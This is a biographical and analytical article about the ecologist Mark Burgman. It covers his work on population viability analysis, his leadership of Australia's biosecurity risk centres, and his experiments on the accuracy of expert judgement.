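# Mark Burgman: from Australian ecologist to risk analyst at Imperial College London

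## Training and early work on extinction risk, to 2005

Mark Burgman is an Australian ecologist and risk analyst. He started by building computer models that estimate how likely a species is to die out, and went on to study the experts whom governments consult when data are too thin for a model. He spent most of his career at the University of Melbourne. His main posts are these:

- 1980s: consultant ecologist and research scientist in Australia, the United States and Switzerland
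- 1990: joins the University of Melbourne, where he becomes a professor in the School of Botany in 2002 and holds the Adrienne Clarke Chair of Botany until 2017
- 2006 to 2013: founding director of the Australian Centre of Excellence for Risk Analysis (ACERA), a government-funded centre at Melbourne
- 2013 to 2017: director of its successor, the Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis (CEBRA)
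- by 2013: editor-in-chief of the journal *Conservation Biology*
- 2017: moves to Imperial College London, where he directs the Centre for Environmental Policy
- 2024: professor at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa

Published biographies give different dates for Burgman's first degree and his Eureka Prize. The First Global Conference on Research Integration and Implementation's *Plenary speaker biography of Mark Burgman* (2013) lists a BSc from the University of New South Wales in 1974, an MSc from Macquarie University in Sydney in 1981 and a PhD from the State University of New York at Stony Brook in 1987. Other accounts date the BSc to 1977, which is more likely because Burgman was born in 1956 and would have been eighteen at most in 1974. The University of Melbourne's *Prof Mark Burgman* page dates his Eureka Prize for Biodiversity Research, an Australian Museum award, to 2006, while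 other sources give 2005. The Australian Academy of Science elected him a fellow in 2006. The Society for Conservation Biology gave him its Distinguished Service Award the same year for "research in population viability analysis, risk management and quantitative modeling", according to his profile at The Conversation. The Royal Society of Victoria gave him a medal in 2013.

While in the United States, Burgman worked at Applied Biomathematics, a small company in Setauket, New York, near the Stony Brook campus, that sells the RAMAS family of programs for simulating animal and plant populations. On its page *Mark Burgman, Ph.D*, the company credits him with helping to develop its software for ecological modelling and risk assessment. Several of his later co-authors came from the same circle.

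At Melbourne he applied risk methods well beyond wildlife. QAECO, an ecology research group at the university, lists fisheries, forestry, irrigation, electrical utilities, mining and national park planning among the settings he worked in. In the early 2000s he also helped set up the university's Office for Environmental Programs, which offers a master's degree taught across faculties and has grown to more than 400 students. Applied Biomathematics says he founded the office; other accounts describe him as one of its founders.

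### How a population model produces a risk

In risk analysis, risk consists of the probability of a bad event and its consequence. Losing ten parrots out of thousands and losing the last ten may both have a probability of one in a hundred, but the consequences are very different. Ecologists who study extinction usually fix the consequence first, by choosing a population size they do not want to go below. They then estimate the probability of going below it within a stated time, which is called the quasi-extinction risk.

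McCarthy, Andelman and Possingham (2003), in *Reliability of Relative Predictions in Population Viability Analysis*, give two reasons for not simply estimating the chance that a population will reach zero: nobody can predict well how its last few individuals will fare, and a steep decline is a concern even if some animals survive it.

Population viability analysis (PVA) is the usual way of getting the number. Frankham, in *Population viability analysis*, dates the technique to the 1980s and describes it as combining steady threats, such as habitat loss, overexploitation and pollution, with chance ones, such as environmental and genetic fluctuations and catastrophes. In outline it goes like this:

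1. The modeller gathers what field biologists know: counts, survival and breeding rates at each age or life stage, and how much those rates vary from year to year.
2. From these the modeller writes rules that turn this year's population into next year's. Most models include some effect of crowding, since animals at high density tend to survive or breed less well.
3. For each simulated year the computer draws the rates at random from their range, so that good and bad years arrive in no fixed order. Many programs also draw each individual's survival separately, which matters once few are left.
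4. The computer runs the population forward for, say, 50 years, then goes back to the start and does it again, hundreds or thousands of times.
5. The share of runs in which the population fell below the threshold is the estimated quasi-extinction risk.
6. The modeller changes something a manager could change, such as the amount of habitat, and looks at whether the risk falls.

To see why repeated runs are useful, suppose a reserve holds 100 animals, and each year the population either rises or falls by 20%, with equal chance. The average yearly change is zero, so after 50 years the mean across all runs is still 100. A manager who saw only the mean would think the population was stable.

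A good year and a bad year multiply the population by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, a loss of 4 percent. The median run has 25 of each and ends with 100 × 0.96²⁵, or about 36 animals. About three runs in four end with fewer than 100 animals, and about 34 percent end below 20, which happens when 23 or fewer of the 50 years are good. A few very lucky runs keep the mean up. Roughly one run in ten has 30 or more good years and ends above 270 animals, and these runs contain more than half of all the animals in the simulation. A real reserve gets only one run, so the lucky runs do not help it. The quasi-extinction risk for a threshold of 20 is higher than 34 percent, because some runs drop below 20 and recover before year 50.

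### Kelp, possums and the 1993 book

In 1990 Burgman and the kelp researcher V. A. Gerard published a population model for giant kelp, the seaweed that forms underwater forests off southern California. The model divides the kelp's life into five stages and simulates the population month by month for up to 20 years. Rates of survival, growth and reproduction depend on light and water temperature, which affect each stage differently, and on density, because the plants compete. The model also includes random variation in the fates of individual plants and in the environment, including El Niño events, the periodic warmings of the Pacific. It estimates the density of each stage and the probability that the adult plants will go extinct. Burgman and Gerard checked the simulations against records from natural kelp beds and reported that the model helped to explain patterns seen there.

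Petersen, Burgman and colleagues had worked on the kelp model for the Southern California Edison Company, an electricity utility (*Development of a population model of giant kelp*, 1989). In a companion report for the same company, *Assessing the longterm impacts of SONGS and natural phenomena*, Petersen (1989) applied a giant kelp model, evidently the same one, to the kelp bed beside the San Onofre nuclear power station (SONGS). The model had to be stochastic because kelp beds shrink and recover naturally, and a utility or a regulator wants to know how much a power station adds to losses that storms and warm years would cause anyway.

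He also modelled orange-bellied parrots, bandicoots, banksias and Leadbeater's possum, a small marsupial of the Victorian mountain forests. *The effect of the initial age-class distribution on extinction risks* (Burgman, Ferson and Lindenmayer, 1995) examined how the ages of the founding possums affect a population's risk of dying out. This matters to anyone planning a reintroduction, because twenty young adults have much better prospects than twenty animals past breeding age.

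*Risk Assessment in Conservation Biology* (1993), which Burgman wrote with Scott Ferson and H. Resit Akçakaya, is a book-length account of the method. Later modellers took from it the quasi-extinction risk curve, which plots the probability of decline against every possible threshold, so that a reader need not accept the modeller's choice of a single one. McCarthy and colleagues cite the book, among other works, for the view that a PVA's relative predictions (for example, that one plan carries less risk than another) are useful even where its absolute predictions are unreliable. They also cite it for the view that much of a model's value is heuristic, meaning that building one helps people to think a problem through and choose between actions.

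### Testing the forecasts on real populations

That argument was convenient for modellers, because hardly anyone had tested the absolute predictions. Critics noticed this, and a court in New South Wales had rejected conclusions based on a PVA because its predictions were too uncertain. Brook, O'Grady and colleagues (2000) set out to test such predictions in *Predictive accuracy of population viability analysis in conservation biology*. Barry Brook, then at Macquarie University, was the lead author, and Burgman was the fourth of six.

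They looked for long field studies of small, isolated or endangered populations with data good enough to build a model, and found 21: eight of birds, eleven of mammals, one of a reptile and one of a fish. They split each record in half, used the first half to estimate the model's parameters, and then tried to predict the second half, which they had kept out of the model. They simulated each population 500 times in each of five software packages, two of them from the RAMAS family.

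Only one of the 21 populations had actually gone extinct, so the team instead tested predictions of quasi-extinction, meaning a fall below a given population size. For each population, they used the model to calculate the size it had, say, a 50 percent chance of falling below. If the models were right on average, about half of the 21 real populations should have fallen below their 50 percent mark.

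| Predicted risk of decline | Expected number of populations | GAPPS | INMAT | RAMAS Metapop | RAMAS Stage | VORTEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.9 | 17 | 16 | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

(GAPPS could not handle the very large fish population, so its expected numbers are 18, 10 and 2.) None of the differences was statistically significant. Projected population sizes were not consistently too high or too low, and the packages largely agreed, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.88 for the probability of decline. Akçakaya, another co-author, worked for the company that sells RAMAS, and Burgman had helped to develop the company's software, but no package did demonstrably better than the rest. Brook and colleagues concluded that PVA was "a valid and sufficiently accurate tool for categorizing and managing endangered species".

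The ecologist Tim Coulson and colleagues objected to this conclusion the following year. They pointed out that most threatened species have much shorter and poorer records than those 21, and that a forecast can be accurate only if survival and breeding rates keep the same average and variability they had while the data were collected. Catastrophes are especially difficult to account for because they have probably wiped out many populations, yet nobody can estimate their probability reliably. Brook's team had already conceded much of this, warning in their paper that the result might not hold where data are few or the rates change substantially, and might not extend to plants, which the sample left out. Coulson's group disputed how many real cases those exceptions cover, and they seem right on that point, since a species is usually listed as threatened because something in its circumstances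 has changed.

Stephen Ellner and three colleagues made a more technical criticism in 2002. The test counted declines across the whole group of 21, and a group total can be right even when the individual forecasts are badly wrong. If a model gives every population a 50 percent risk, but half really face 10 percent and the other half 90, about half will decline, as predicted, even though the forecast was wrong for every one. Ellner's group found the same problem in simulations. They simulated populations whose true risks they knew, fitted models to 12 years of data and forecast the next 12. The group totals matched closely, as in the *Nature* paper, while the estimates for single species scattered widely. They also noted that the test could detect little with so few populations. In the bottom row of the table, counts of 1 and 4 both pass as agreement with an expected 2.1. Earlier work by two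 of the group had suggested that estimating an extinction probability precisely takes five to ten times as many years of data as the forecast covers, or at least 250 years of counts for a 50-year forecast.

Brook, Burgman and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Conservation Biology* with *Critiques of PVA Ask the Wrong Questions* (2002). In the subtitle, they accused the critics of throwing out "the heuristic baby" along with "the numerical bath water". This defence repeated the position of the 1993 book and differed from the one in *Nature*, which had relied on the numbers being accurate.

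Simulations by McCarthy and colleagues support the heuristic defence. They used a model with 10 years of data on each of 160 imaginary species to forecast extinction risk over the next 100 years. The absolute forecasts could be close to worthless. For a quarter of the species, the middle 90 percent of the estimates covered at least 0.96 of the range from 0 to 1. Yet the same model identified the better of two management plans 67 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. With 100 years of data, the figure rose above 90 percent. A PVA built on a short record can therefore help a manager choose between two plans, but can still be a poor guide to whether a particular species is likely to survive the century.

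### Models against judgement

The alternative to a model is to ask someone who knows the species, and agencies in the United States and elsewhere were already listing endangered species partly on that basis. McCarthy, Keith and twelve colleagues, including Burgman, tested the two approaches in *Comparing predictions of extinction risk using models and subjective judgement* (2004). They invented nine species, including a frog, a snail, an owl and a salmon, and wrote a detailed model of each, which they kept secret. They then released ten years of imperfect survey data and invited anyone to predict the risks of decline. Entrants could question a "Sensible Biologist", who knew the true models but answered only what a field worker could plausibly know.

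For the four species that drew most entries, the nine modellers in the main comparison missed the true risk by 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ten ecologists who relied on judgement missed it by 0.27. Over 50 years the errors were almost equal, at 0.28 for the modellers and 0.29 for the ecologists. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the organisers had excluded three model entries that they expected to do badly, and which did. The models were clearly less biased. Their errors fell on both sides of the truth, while people using judgement mostly put the risk too high. Citing psychological research, McCarthy and colleagues warned that such biases are likely to vary with a person's stake in the outcome. They preferred models, partly because anyone can inspect and correct a model's assumptions, although a model took a day or two to build and a judgement took an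 hour or two.

Burgman's book *Risks and Decisions for Conservation and Environmental Management* (2005) covers environmental risk in general, not only the risk to species. It describes technical tools such as Monte Carlo simulation (the repeated random runs used in a PVA, applied here to other risks) and logic trees, which break an accident down into the events that lead to it. Burgman argues that such tools make an assessment transparent and internally consistent. The book also deals at length with the psychology of risk, the different kinds of uncertainty, and the use and abuse of expert judgement. For most species, and for a pest that has not yet reached the country, an agency that needs a number has to ask an expert because there are too few data to build a model and then check it. Brook and colleagues had searched for populations with long and good enough records to do both, and had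 found 21.

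## Founding and leading a government risk centre, 2006 to 2017

Australia's agriculture department is an agency of that kind. It runs the country's biosecurity system, which keeps foreign pests and diseases out and contains those that get in, so it must decide which fruit, animals and ships may enter and on what conditions. Its decisions are often unpopular. In July 2004 the government reorganised how it made quarantine policy and announced an independent panel to assess comments on draft import risk assessments. *Changes at Biosecurity Australia* (2004), an article on the seed-industry news site SeedQuest, links the changes to widespread complaints from agricultural interests.

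On 30 September, during an election campaign, the governing Liberal Party promised to set up a "Centre of Excellence for Risk Analysis". The CRCNPB, a plant biosecurity group then bidding for federal money, reported the promise in its newsletter alongside other quarantine measures worth A$26 million. After winning the election, the government budgeted A$6.0 million over four years for the centre. According to *Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry* (2005), a chapter of the Australian Government's budget papers, the centre was to develop techniques for biosecurity risk analysis and build Australian expertise in import risk assessment.

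The department had its own reason for wanting the centre. CEBRA's *Overview*, a summary of the centre's projects, says the centre was set up to support a move towards risk-based regulation. A risk-based regulator puts most of its effort into the goods most likely to carry a serious pest and lets much of the rest through unopened. To do this, it needs an estimate of the risk from each kind of cargo.

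ACERA opened at the University of Melbourne in March 2006 with Burgman as director. Its first funding period, ACERA I, ran to 2009, with A$1.8 million or A$1.9 million budgeted for each full year. ACERA II followed from 2009 to 2013. In 2013 the department awarded the university A$7.8 million over four years from 1 July, and the centre became CEBRA, again under Burgman, according to LabOnline's *Centre for researching biosecurity risk analysis*.

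New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries also began funding the centre at about the same time. The Department of Agriculture's *Centre of excellence for biosecurity risk analysis* page dates this to July 2013. *Working with government* (2020), a book chapter that uses the centre as its main example, gives 2014. That is probably a mistake, because New Zealand had signed on by May 2013.

### How a project ran

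Under the rules of 2006, staff of the centre and the department outlined projects, a scientific panel scored them and the department approved them. The centre's staff then did the research, consulting officials along the way. Andrew Robinson, a Melbourne statistician, led much of the centre's work on inspection. In his slides, *Translating information into change*, Robinson (2017) described what usually followed the research as "Reports Duly Noted" and summed up the result as "Academic success; Regulatory failure." The problems he listed included mutual distrust, different ideas of a deadline, officials who did not reply, staff turnover and dress codes.

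CEBRA's research started from the regulator's question. Each year senior executives of the two governments chose themes and priorities, which researchers and officials developed into detailed project plans, each with a budget and a strategy for using the results. A research leader at the centre worked with a project manager in government. A senior official sponsored each project and helped to find data and staff time, and a government co-author was responsible for implementation. Independent scientists reviewed each proposal and final report. A board with an independent chair and members from the university and both governments oversaw the centre, which published most of its reports on its website.

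This arrangement is called shared governance. *Governance for Effective Policy-Relevant Scientific Research* (Burgman, 2015) describes its strengths and weaknesses. Its main advantage is that somebody inside the department already wants the answer, has supplied the data and has to use the result. Shared governance also led the researchers to subjects they had not planned to study, including the reliability of expert judgement.

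It has drawbacks for the researchers. *Working with government* lists frequent progress reports, slow approvals and sponsors who want to widen a project halfway through, although it says the paperwork is generally no worse than for an ordinary grant. Robinson calls the project management rigorous and unpleasant. Researchers also have to put their partner's problem ahead of their own interests, and the chapter says that "not all researchers are capable of such adjustments". There is also a risk that a team with a long contract will not try hard enough to meet its milestones.

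The more serious worry is the centre's independence. The department pays for the centre, chooses most of its questions, must agree to changes in a project, comments on the final report and decides every few years whether to renew the grant. But the agreement with the university puts the centre's work in the public domain and leaves researchers free to publish and comment. The department may disown advice it thinks wrong. It also benefits from the centre being independent, because other countries can challenge its biosecurity decisions, and analysis by an institute it controlled would do little to defend them. *Working with government* says that industry and the wider community see the researchers as independent, but the only source it cites is Burgman's own article.

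These protections apply more to a study's findings than to the choice of what to study. An official who would rather not know whether a programme works can choose not to propose a study of it. CEBRA set aside 20 percent of its budget for "blue-sky" research, which gives researchers some room to propose topics themselves, but that money is meant for topics that may not solve the most pressing policy questions.

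Karen Schneider's career shows how close the department and the centre became. While at the department, she sat on the centre's advisory board, commissioned projects from it as head of the Animal Division, and worked with it as head of the department's research bureau. She then joined CEBRA as a research fellow. In a testimonial in the centre's overview, Schneider says that the model produced genuine partnerships and a better understanding of each other's roles. She may well be right, but she is not an independent judge of the centre because she worked for both organisations.

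### Inspecting less at the border

Others did most of the centre's research. CEBRA's *References*, the bibliography for its overview, has 108 entries. Burgman is first author of four reports and a book, and Robinson is first author of sixteen reports. One of Burgman's reports, written with three colleagues in 2011, compared how Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States assess the risk of imports. According to CEBRA's *Import risk analysis*, the report also outlined the features of an ideal system.

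Robinson led the work on inspection. Foot-and-mouth disease broke out in Britain in 2001, costing about £8 billion, and Australia responded by checking far more of what arrived. By 2008 its inspectors were monitoring about 370,000 aircraft baggage containers, 2 million sea containers and 2.7 million documents a year. That year Robinson, Burgman and four staff of the Australian Quarantine and Inspection Service, then responsible for border inspection, wrote a review of how the service should divide its effort.

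Inspections can catch contaminated items, and they also help the agency estimate how common contamination is. Where contamination is rare, most inspections find nothing, and a random sample is enough to monitor the rate. Suppose inspectors open 14,000 of 370,000 aircans at random and find nothing wrong. If 80 or more of the 370,000 had been contaminated, the inspectors would have had a better than 95 percent chance of finding at least one, so the agency can be fairly confident that the true number is below 80. Whether that is low enough depends on the harm a contaminated aircan could do, since a level that is tolerable for a common garden pest may not be tolerable for foot-and-mouth disease. The calculation also assumes that inspectors never miss contamination in the aircans they open. Robinson says the lesson of this project was that inspection data are imperfect.

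The centre gave the department a spreadsheet tool for making such choices. By 2014 the yearly counts had fallen to 14,000 aircans, 370,000 sea containers and 16,000 documents. These figures show how much work the department saved, which is easier to measure than how many pests got in. *Working with government* says that aircans still pose a very low risk, but it gives no contamination rates before or after the change.

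For plant products the centre used a rule that takes account of each importer's record. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Inspectors check every consignment until a set number in a row have passed.
2. They then check only a random fraction.
3. If one fails, they go back to checking everything.

If the rule requires ten passes in a row before inspectors sample only one consignment in ten, an importer whose consignments fail once in a hundred will have about 11 percent of them inspected over time. An importer whose consignments fail one time in five will have about 51 percent inspected. Importers can lower their inspection rate by sending cleaner goods, and other CEBRA researchers ran economic experiments to find out how importers respond to that incentive.

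According to Robinson, a variant of the rule, applied to dried fruit, herbs, nuts, grain and some fresh fruit, had saved more than 3,500 inspections and A$630,000 by 2017. Its weak point was how the department chose the numbers in it. *CBIS/CSP sensitivity* (2020), a later CEBRA report, found that the department had set them by running simulations on past inspection records, without considering how the rules related to the biosecurity risk of each product. Under such a rule, an importer with a clean record gets the same relief however much damage the next pest could do.

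### Ships' hulls

Burgman led the centre's biofouling project. Biofouling is the growth of barnacles, weed and other organisms on a ship's hull, which can carry foreign species from port to port. CEBRA's *Development of a marine spatial analysis model for improved biofouling risk assessment* says that biofouling on ships arriving from abroad was unmanaged at the time. The department had a risk assessment tool, but it could not be used to identify dangerous routes because it did not compare the water at a ship's last ports with the water at Australian ports, and both with the temperatures each unwanted species can tolerate.

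The department supplied a sponsor and two project leaders, and the national science agency CSIRO was a collaborator. The team planned to compare several spatial models and find one accurate enough to be useful and simple enough for non-experts. Nobody had built a workable model of the process, from a larva on a hull to a colony in a harbour, so the team instead asked experts to rate the relative risk of different scenarios, following the centre's elicitation procedure. The resulting model scores a vessel on how its owner manages fouling, what a recent hull survey found, where the ship has been and what the Australian ports are like. S. Barry was first author of the final report in 2015, and CEBRA's *Expert judgement* says that the results went into departmental protocols.

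The centre claims only that the method is suitable for ranking relative risks. An officer can use the ranking to decide which of two ships to inspect first, but it does not give the probability that either will bring in a pest. McCarthy's simulations had shown much the same limit in population models built on short records. The hull model also had weaker support, because its inputs were judgements.

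### Disasters with no record

James Franklin, a mathematician at the University of New South Wales, led the review of extreme risks, one of the centre's earliest projects. An extreme risk is a very rare event with very large consequences. Such risks are usually hard to assess because there are too few past cases to count, or none. *Assessment of strategies for evaluating extreme risks* (2007) includes the Australian government's analysis of whether apples from New Zealand would bring in fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. Other cases come from technical failures and from banking. Franklin had already described Basel II, the international rules on how banks must deal with risk, in *Risk-driven global compliance regimes in banking and accounting* (2006).

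Banks have a similar problem, because a fraud large enough to ruin a bank will probably not appear in its own records. Franklin reviewed the methods banks use to detect fraud, and extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the largest recorded events to estimate the chance of events larger than any on record. The report also covers Bayesian methods, qualitative reasoning and adversarial procedures. It concluded that an assessment of extreme risk should include quantitative analysis even where data are poor, but that the most effective strategies favour qualitative reasoning in the final conclusion.

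This conclusion is less clear-cut than the inspection rules and hard to turn into a procedure. A regulator who follows it has to explain why the final judgement differs from the number, and an importer or a foreign government may suspect that the regulator decided first and found reasons afterwards. CEBRA reports a change in the department's practice for the hull model, but its account of this project mentions none.

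### Reviews, and the centre after 2017

Outside reviewers have assessed the centre after each funding cycle. The latest review described in the Inspector-General of Biosecurity's *Strategy, governance and planning to strategically manage the department's biosecurity science resource* (2024) is ACIL Allen Consulting's, completed in March 2020. ACIL Allen found that the research was of high quality, had an impact and met the programme's objectives, but was less satisfied with how the centre and the department picked projects, managed them and arranged collaborations. Officials told the reviewers that project selection was reactive and lacked strategy, with branches of the department competing for their own priorities. This weakness is foreseeable when the research questions come from the regulator. Burgman had left for London three years earlier, so the findings do not reflect his leadership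 alone.

The centre responded by changing its governance and introducing new performance measures and projects lasting several years. The government then granted about A$7.5 million to keep it at Melbourne until June 2025. AFDJ's *Funding ensures CEBRA stays at Melbourne University* also reports that in 2020 CEBRA valued Australia's biosecurity system at A$314 billion over 50 years, an average return of A$30 for every dollar the government invests. Burgman no longer had a role in directing the centre by then. Independence matters most for results like this one, since the department that runs the system was paying for the valuation.

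In 2024 the Inspector-General, who reviews the department's biosecurity work, thought the programme was well administered but found problems on the government's side. The department's committee overseeing CEBRA had been suspended since March 2023, which disrupted the centre's dealings with senior officials. CEBRA's projects end when it delivers its reports, leaving the department to put the findings into practice, but the department had no framework for measuring their long-term benefit. Some officials told the Inspector-General that users of science looked for results that confirmed what they already believed.

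In 2025 the government awarded the university another A$6.4 million over three years, with a possible fourth. The Minister for Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Vital biosecurity risk research program receives new grant from Albanese Labor Government* lists monitoring tools, predictive models and research for regulatory decisions among the work the grant will fund. Robinson is now chief executive, and New Zealand is still a partner, according to the University of Melbourne's *Vital biosecurity risk research program receives funding boost*. The new grant is worth about A$2.1 million a year, compared with A$1.95 million a year for Burgman's last one in 2013, so after inflation the Australian government is paying less for the centre than it did then.

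## Experiments on how accurate experts are

Burgman doubted expert advice well before he ran experiments on it. When he reviewed lists of threatened plants, he concluded that most changes between editions came from changes in what botanists knew, not from anything people had done to the plants. He told Times Higher Education that politicians and the public trust scientists to be balanced in their advice, but "of course we are not."

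Burgman (2001) argued in *Flaws in subjective assessments of ecological risks and means for correcting them* that the standard Australian method of rating risks in words hid most of the uncertainty behind the ratings. In *Expert frailties in conservation risk assessment and listing decisions*, Burgman (2004) applied this criticism to the scientists who decide which species to list as threatened. In *Protocol for listing threatened species can forecast extinction* (Keith, McCarthy and colleagues, 2004), which Burgman co-wrote, eight assessors applied one set of listing rules to 18 pairs of birds and mammals. In each pair, one species had since died out and the other had survived. Some assessors did much better than others, and combining their views improved the result.

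Burgman used "frailties" to mean faults that experts share with everyone else. *Redefining expertise and improving ecological judgment* (Burgman, Carr and colleagues, 2011) lists several. The wording of a question and the ease of recalling an example both sway experts. Experts also give ranges that are too narrow, and they stray outside their specialism without noticing. High standing makes these faults worse because other people hesitate to challenge them.

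### Reputation and accuracy

Governments usually seek advice from the person with the best reputation, and *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether that works. In 2010 the team, mostly from ACERA or elsewhere at Melbourne, ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for people working in quarantine, frog biology, public health, risk analysis and weed ecology. Participants ranged from near-novices to people with 50 years' experience or 270 publications, and 123 of the 124 let the team use their answers.

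Participants first told one another about their training and experience, taking only about a minute each in some workshops. Each then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well everyone in the room, including themselves, would do in a test. The test had five to ten questions about quantities in their field, which the organisers took from unpublished results and regulators' databases. After answering alone, participants saw one another's answers, discussed them and answered again in private.

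The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. In the last two columns, a negative number means the more respected people made smaller errors.

| Workshop | People | Own score and peers' score | Peers' score and years of experience | Peers' score and error, first answers | Peers' score and error, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, Melbourne | 21 | 0.68 | 0.55 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
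| Biosecurity, Christchurch | 24 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.90 | 0.59 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.94 | 0.62 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

Participants agreed closely about who the experts were, even in groups of strangers, and based their rankings mostly on years of experience. But the rankings were a poor guide to accuracy, and none of the correlations with error was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them.

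Five of the six final correlations are negative, so respected people tended to do a little better. The workshops were too small to detect a modest effect. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to count as significant, and the risk analysts' correlation fell just short of that. People answered only five to ten questions each, so luck must have affected the scores a good deal, which hides real differences between people. The average final correlation across the six workshops, weighted by size, is about −0.18. This means reputation accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in accuracy, so it is little help in choosing an adviser.

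Discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop. In five of the six, the group's average answer after discussion was about as good as, or better than, the answer of its most respected member. This comparison favors the group, because the team used the respected member's answers from before the discussion.

### The IDEA protocol

The workshops used an early form of what became the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Burgman's group developed it because the Australian government wanted help with biosecurity decisions. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend recruiting 10 to 20 people who differ in age, background and specialism. The only firm requirement is that they understand the questions. The procedure then runs as follows:

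1. Investigate. Each expert researches the questions and answers alone, without talking to the others.
2. Discuss. A facilitator shows everyone's answers under code names and asks what could make the true value higher or lower. The experts compare evidence and sort out what the question means, but do not try to agree.
3. Estimate. Each expert answers again, privately.
4. Aggregate. An analyst averages the second answers.

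For a quantity, every answer has four parts, always in the same order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
2. What is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give their best estimate third because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it. They choose their own confidence level because earlier experiments by Andrew Speirs-Bridge, Burgman and others had found that this makes experts less overconfident than if they are asked directly for, say, an 80 percent range.

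The analyst then has to put ranges with different confidence levels on the same scale, usually 80 percent. Suppose an expert gives a best estimate of 50 and a range of 40 to 70, with 60 percent confidence. The analyst multiplies each side of the range by 80/60:

- lower end: 50 − (50 − 40) × 80/60 = 36.7
- upper end: 50 + (70 − 50) × 80/60 = 76.7

If an expert gave the same range with 100 percent confidence, it would narrow to 42–66. Experts who think the new range misstates their view can change it in the second round.

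This arithmetic is easy to explain, but it assumes that a range widens in proportion to confidence. If an expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve, going from 60 to 80 percent confidence requires widening the range by about half, while the formula widens it by only a third. Hemming and colleagues say that using other methods makes little difference to the graphs the experts discuss. The choice of method matters more when someone later scores the ranges.

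### Starfish, coral and river water

Victoria Hemming, then a doctoral student at Melbourne, led a test of the whole protocol, with Burgman as last author. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues asked 14 questions about what monitoring of the Great Barrier Reef would soon record, including coral bleaching, water temperature and the discharge of the Burdekin River. They could score only 13, because the agency that counts stranded turtles changed its methods. Seventy-six people answered the first round in March 2016, and 58 stayed for the second. Participants worked in eight groups, entirely by teleconference and email.

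One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would count per two-minute tow at Rib Reef. In one group, all but one member answered 0.5 or fewer, but the remaining answer was high enough to raise the group's average to 10.16. After discussion, three members changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. Much of the benefit of discussion seems to come from correcting cases like this, in which somebody has misread the question or mixed up the units, so a better estimate does not necessarily mean that the group has learned much about the subject.

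Across all the questions, 36 of the 44 people who changed a best estimate became more accurate overall. Most changed few answers, and about two-thirds of a typical person's changes were improvements. Only 52 percent of the changes in the group averages were improvements. Averaging people's answers helped more reliably than revising them. After the second round, six of the eight group averages were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. Pooling the answers of all 58 people did no better than a typical group of five to nine.

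The scoring penalizes large mistakes rather lightly. It first rescales each question by the range of everybody's answers, so one extreme answer shrinks the differences between the others. Somebody answered 60 to the starfish question, so a person who answered 4, nearly thirty times too high, would lose less than 0.03 on a scale that runs to about 0.3.

Hemming and colleagues found that years of experience, self-rated knowledge, age, job title and employer did not identify the best judges in advance. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than those who had not, and their ranges contained the true answer on about two more of the 13 questions, but further publications made no difference. Women's 80 percent ranges contained the true answer 81 percent of the time and men's 61 percent, partly because the women gave wider ranges. Participants had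 nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts. Because the study tested so many traits, one or two differences could be due to chance, so both findings need repeating before anyone uses them to choose a panel.

### Predicting which findings replicate

In 2019 a Melbourne team applied the protocol to social science, where many published results do not recur when other researchers repeat the study. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment. Burgman, by then at Imperial, was the second-last of its 19 authors. The team gave 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, 25 published claims that others had already tried to replicate. Working in five groups of five, the participants had about 15 minutes to read each claim and estimate its chance of replicating, and 15 minutes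 to discuss it.

The average estimate was on the right side of 50 percent for 21 of the 25 claims, or 84 percent. Betting markets had been right 71 to 86 percent of the time on the larger sets of studies from which the claims came. Individual accuracy was less impressive. The team measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a person who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Before discussion, the participants scored between 0.127 and 0.251, so the weakest did about as well as someone who always says 50 percent.

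Discussion lowered the average score by 0.03. It improved 254 estimates, worsened 121 and left 250 unchanged. The people who changed their minds most ended up the most accurate, and those who rated their own expertise highly changed their minds less.

Unlike the reef study, this one found some traits that predicted accuracy. Participants did better if they scored well on a statistics quiz, had taken more statistics courses or had experience of pre-registration, which means publishing a study plan before collecting data. Those who gave more kinds of reason for their estimates were also somewhat more accurate. Most of these results come from exploratory analyses of only 25 people, but they make sense because judging whether a result will replicate is largely a statistical task. Relevant skill may well predict accuracy when researchers measure it directly instead of inferring it from a job title.

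### Work for American intelligence

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the protocol's longest trial. From 2011 it ran a four-year tournament in which five university teams forecast political, economic and military events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues (2018) analysed the answers of the 150 people who used IDEA. Most of those who changed their forecasts after discussion moved towards the right answer. People who posted more comments and read more of the shared material were more accurate, but people's confidence was almost no guide to their accuracy.

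The tournament had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, as Hanea and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. The reef and replication studies lacked such a group too. Keenness may also lead some participants both to comment more and to forecast better.

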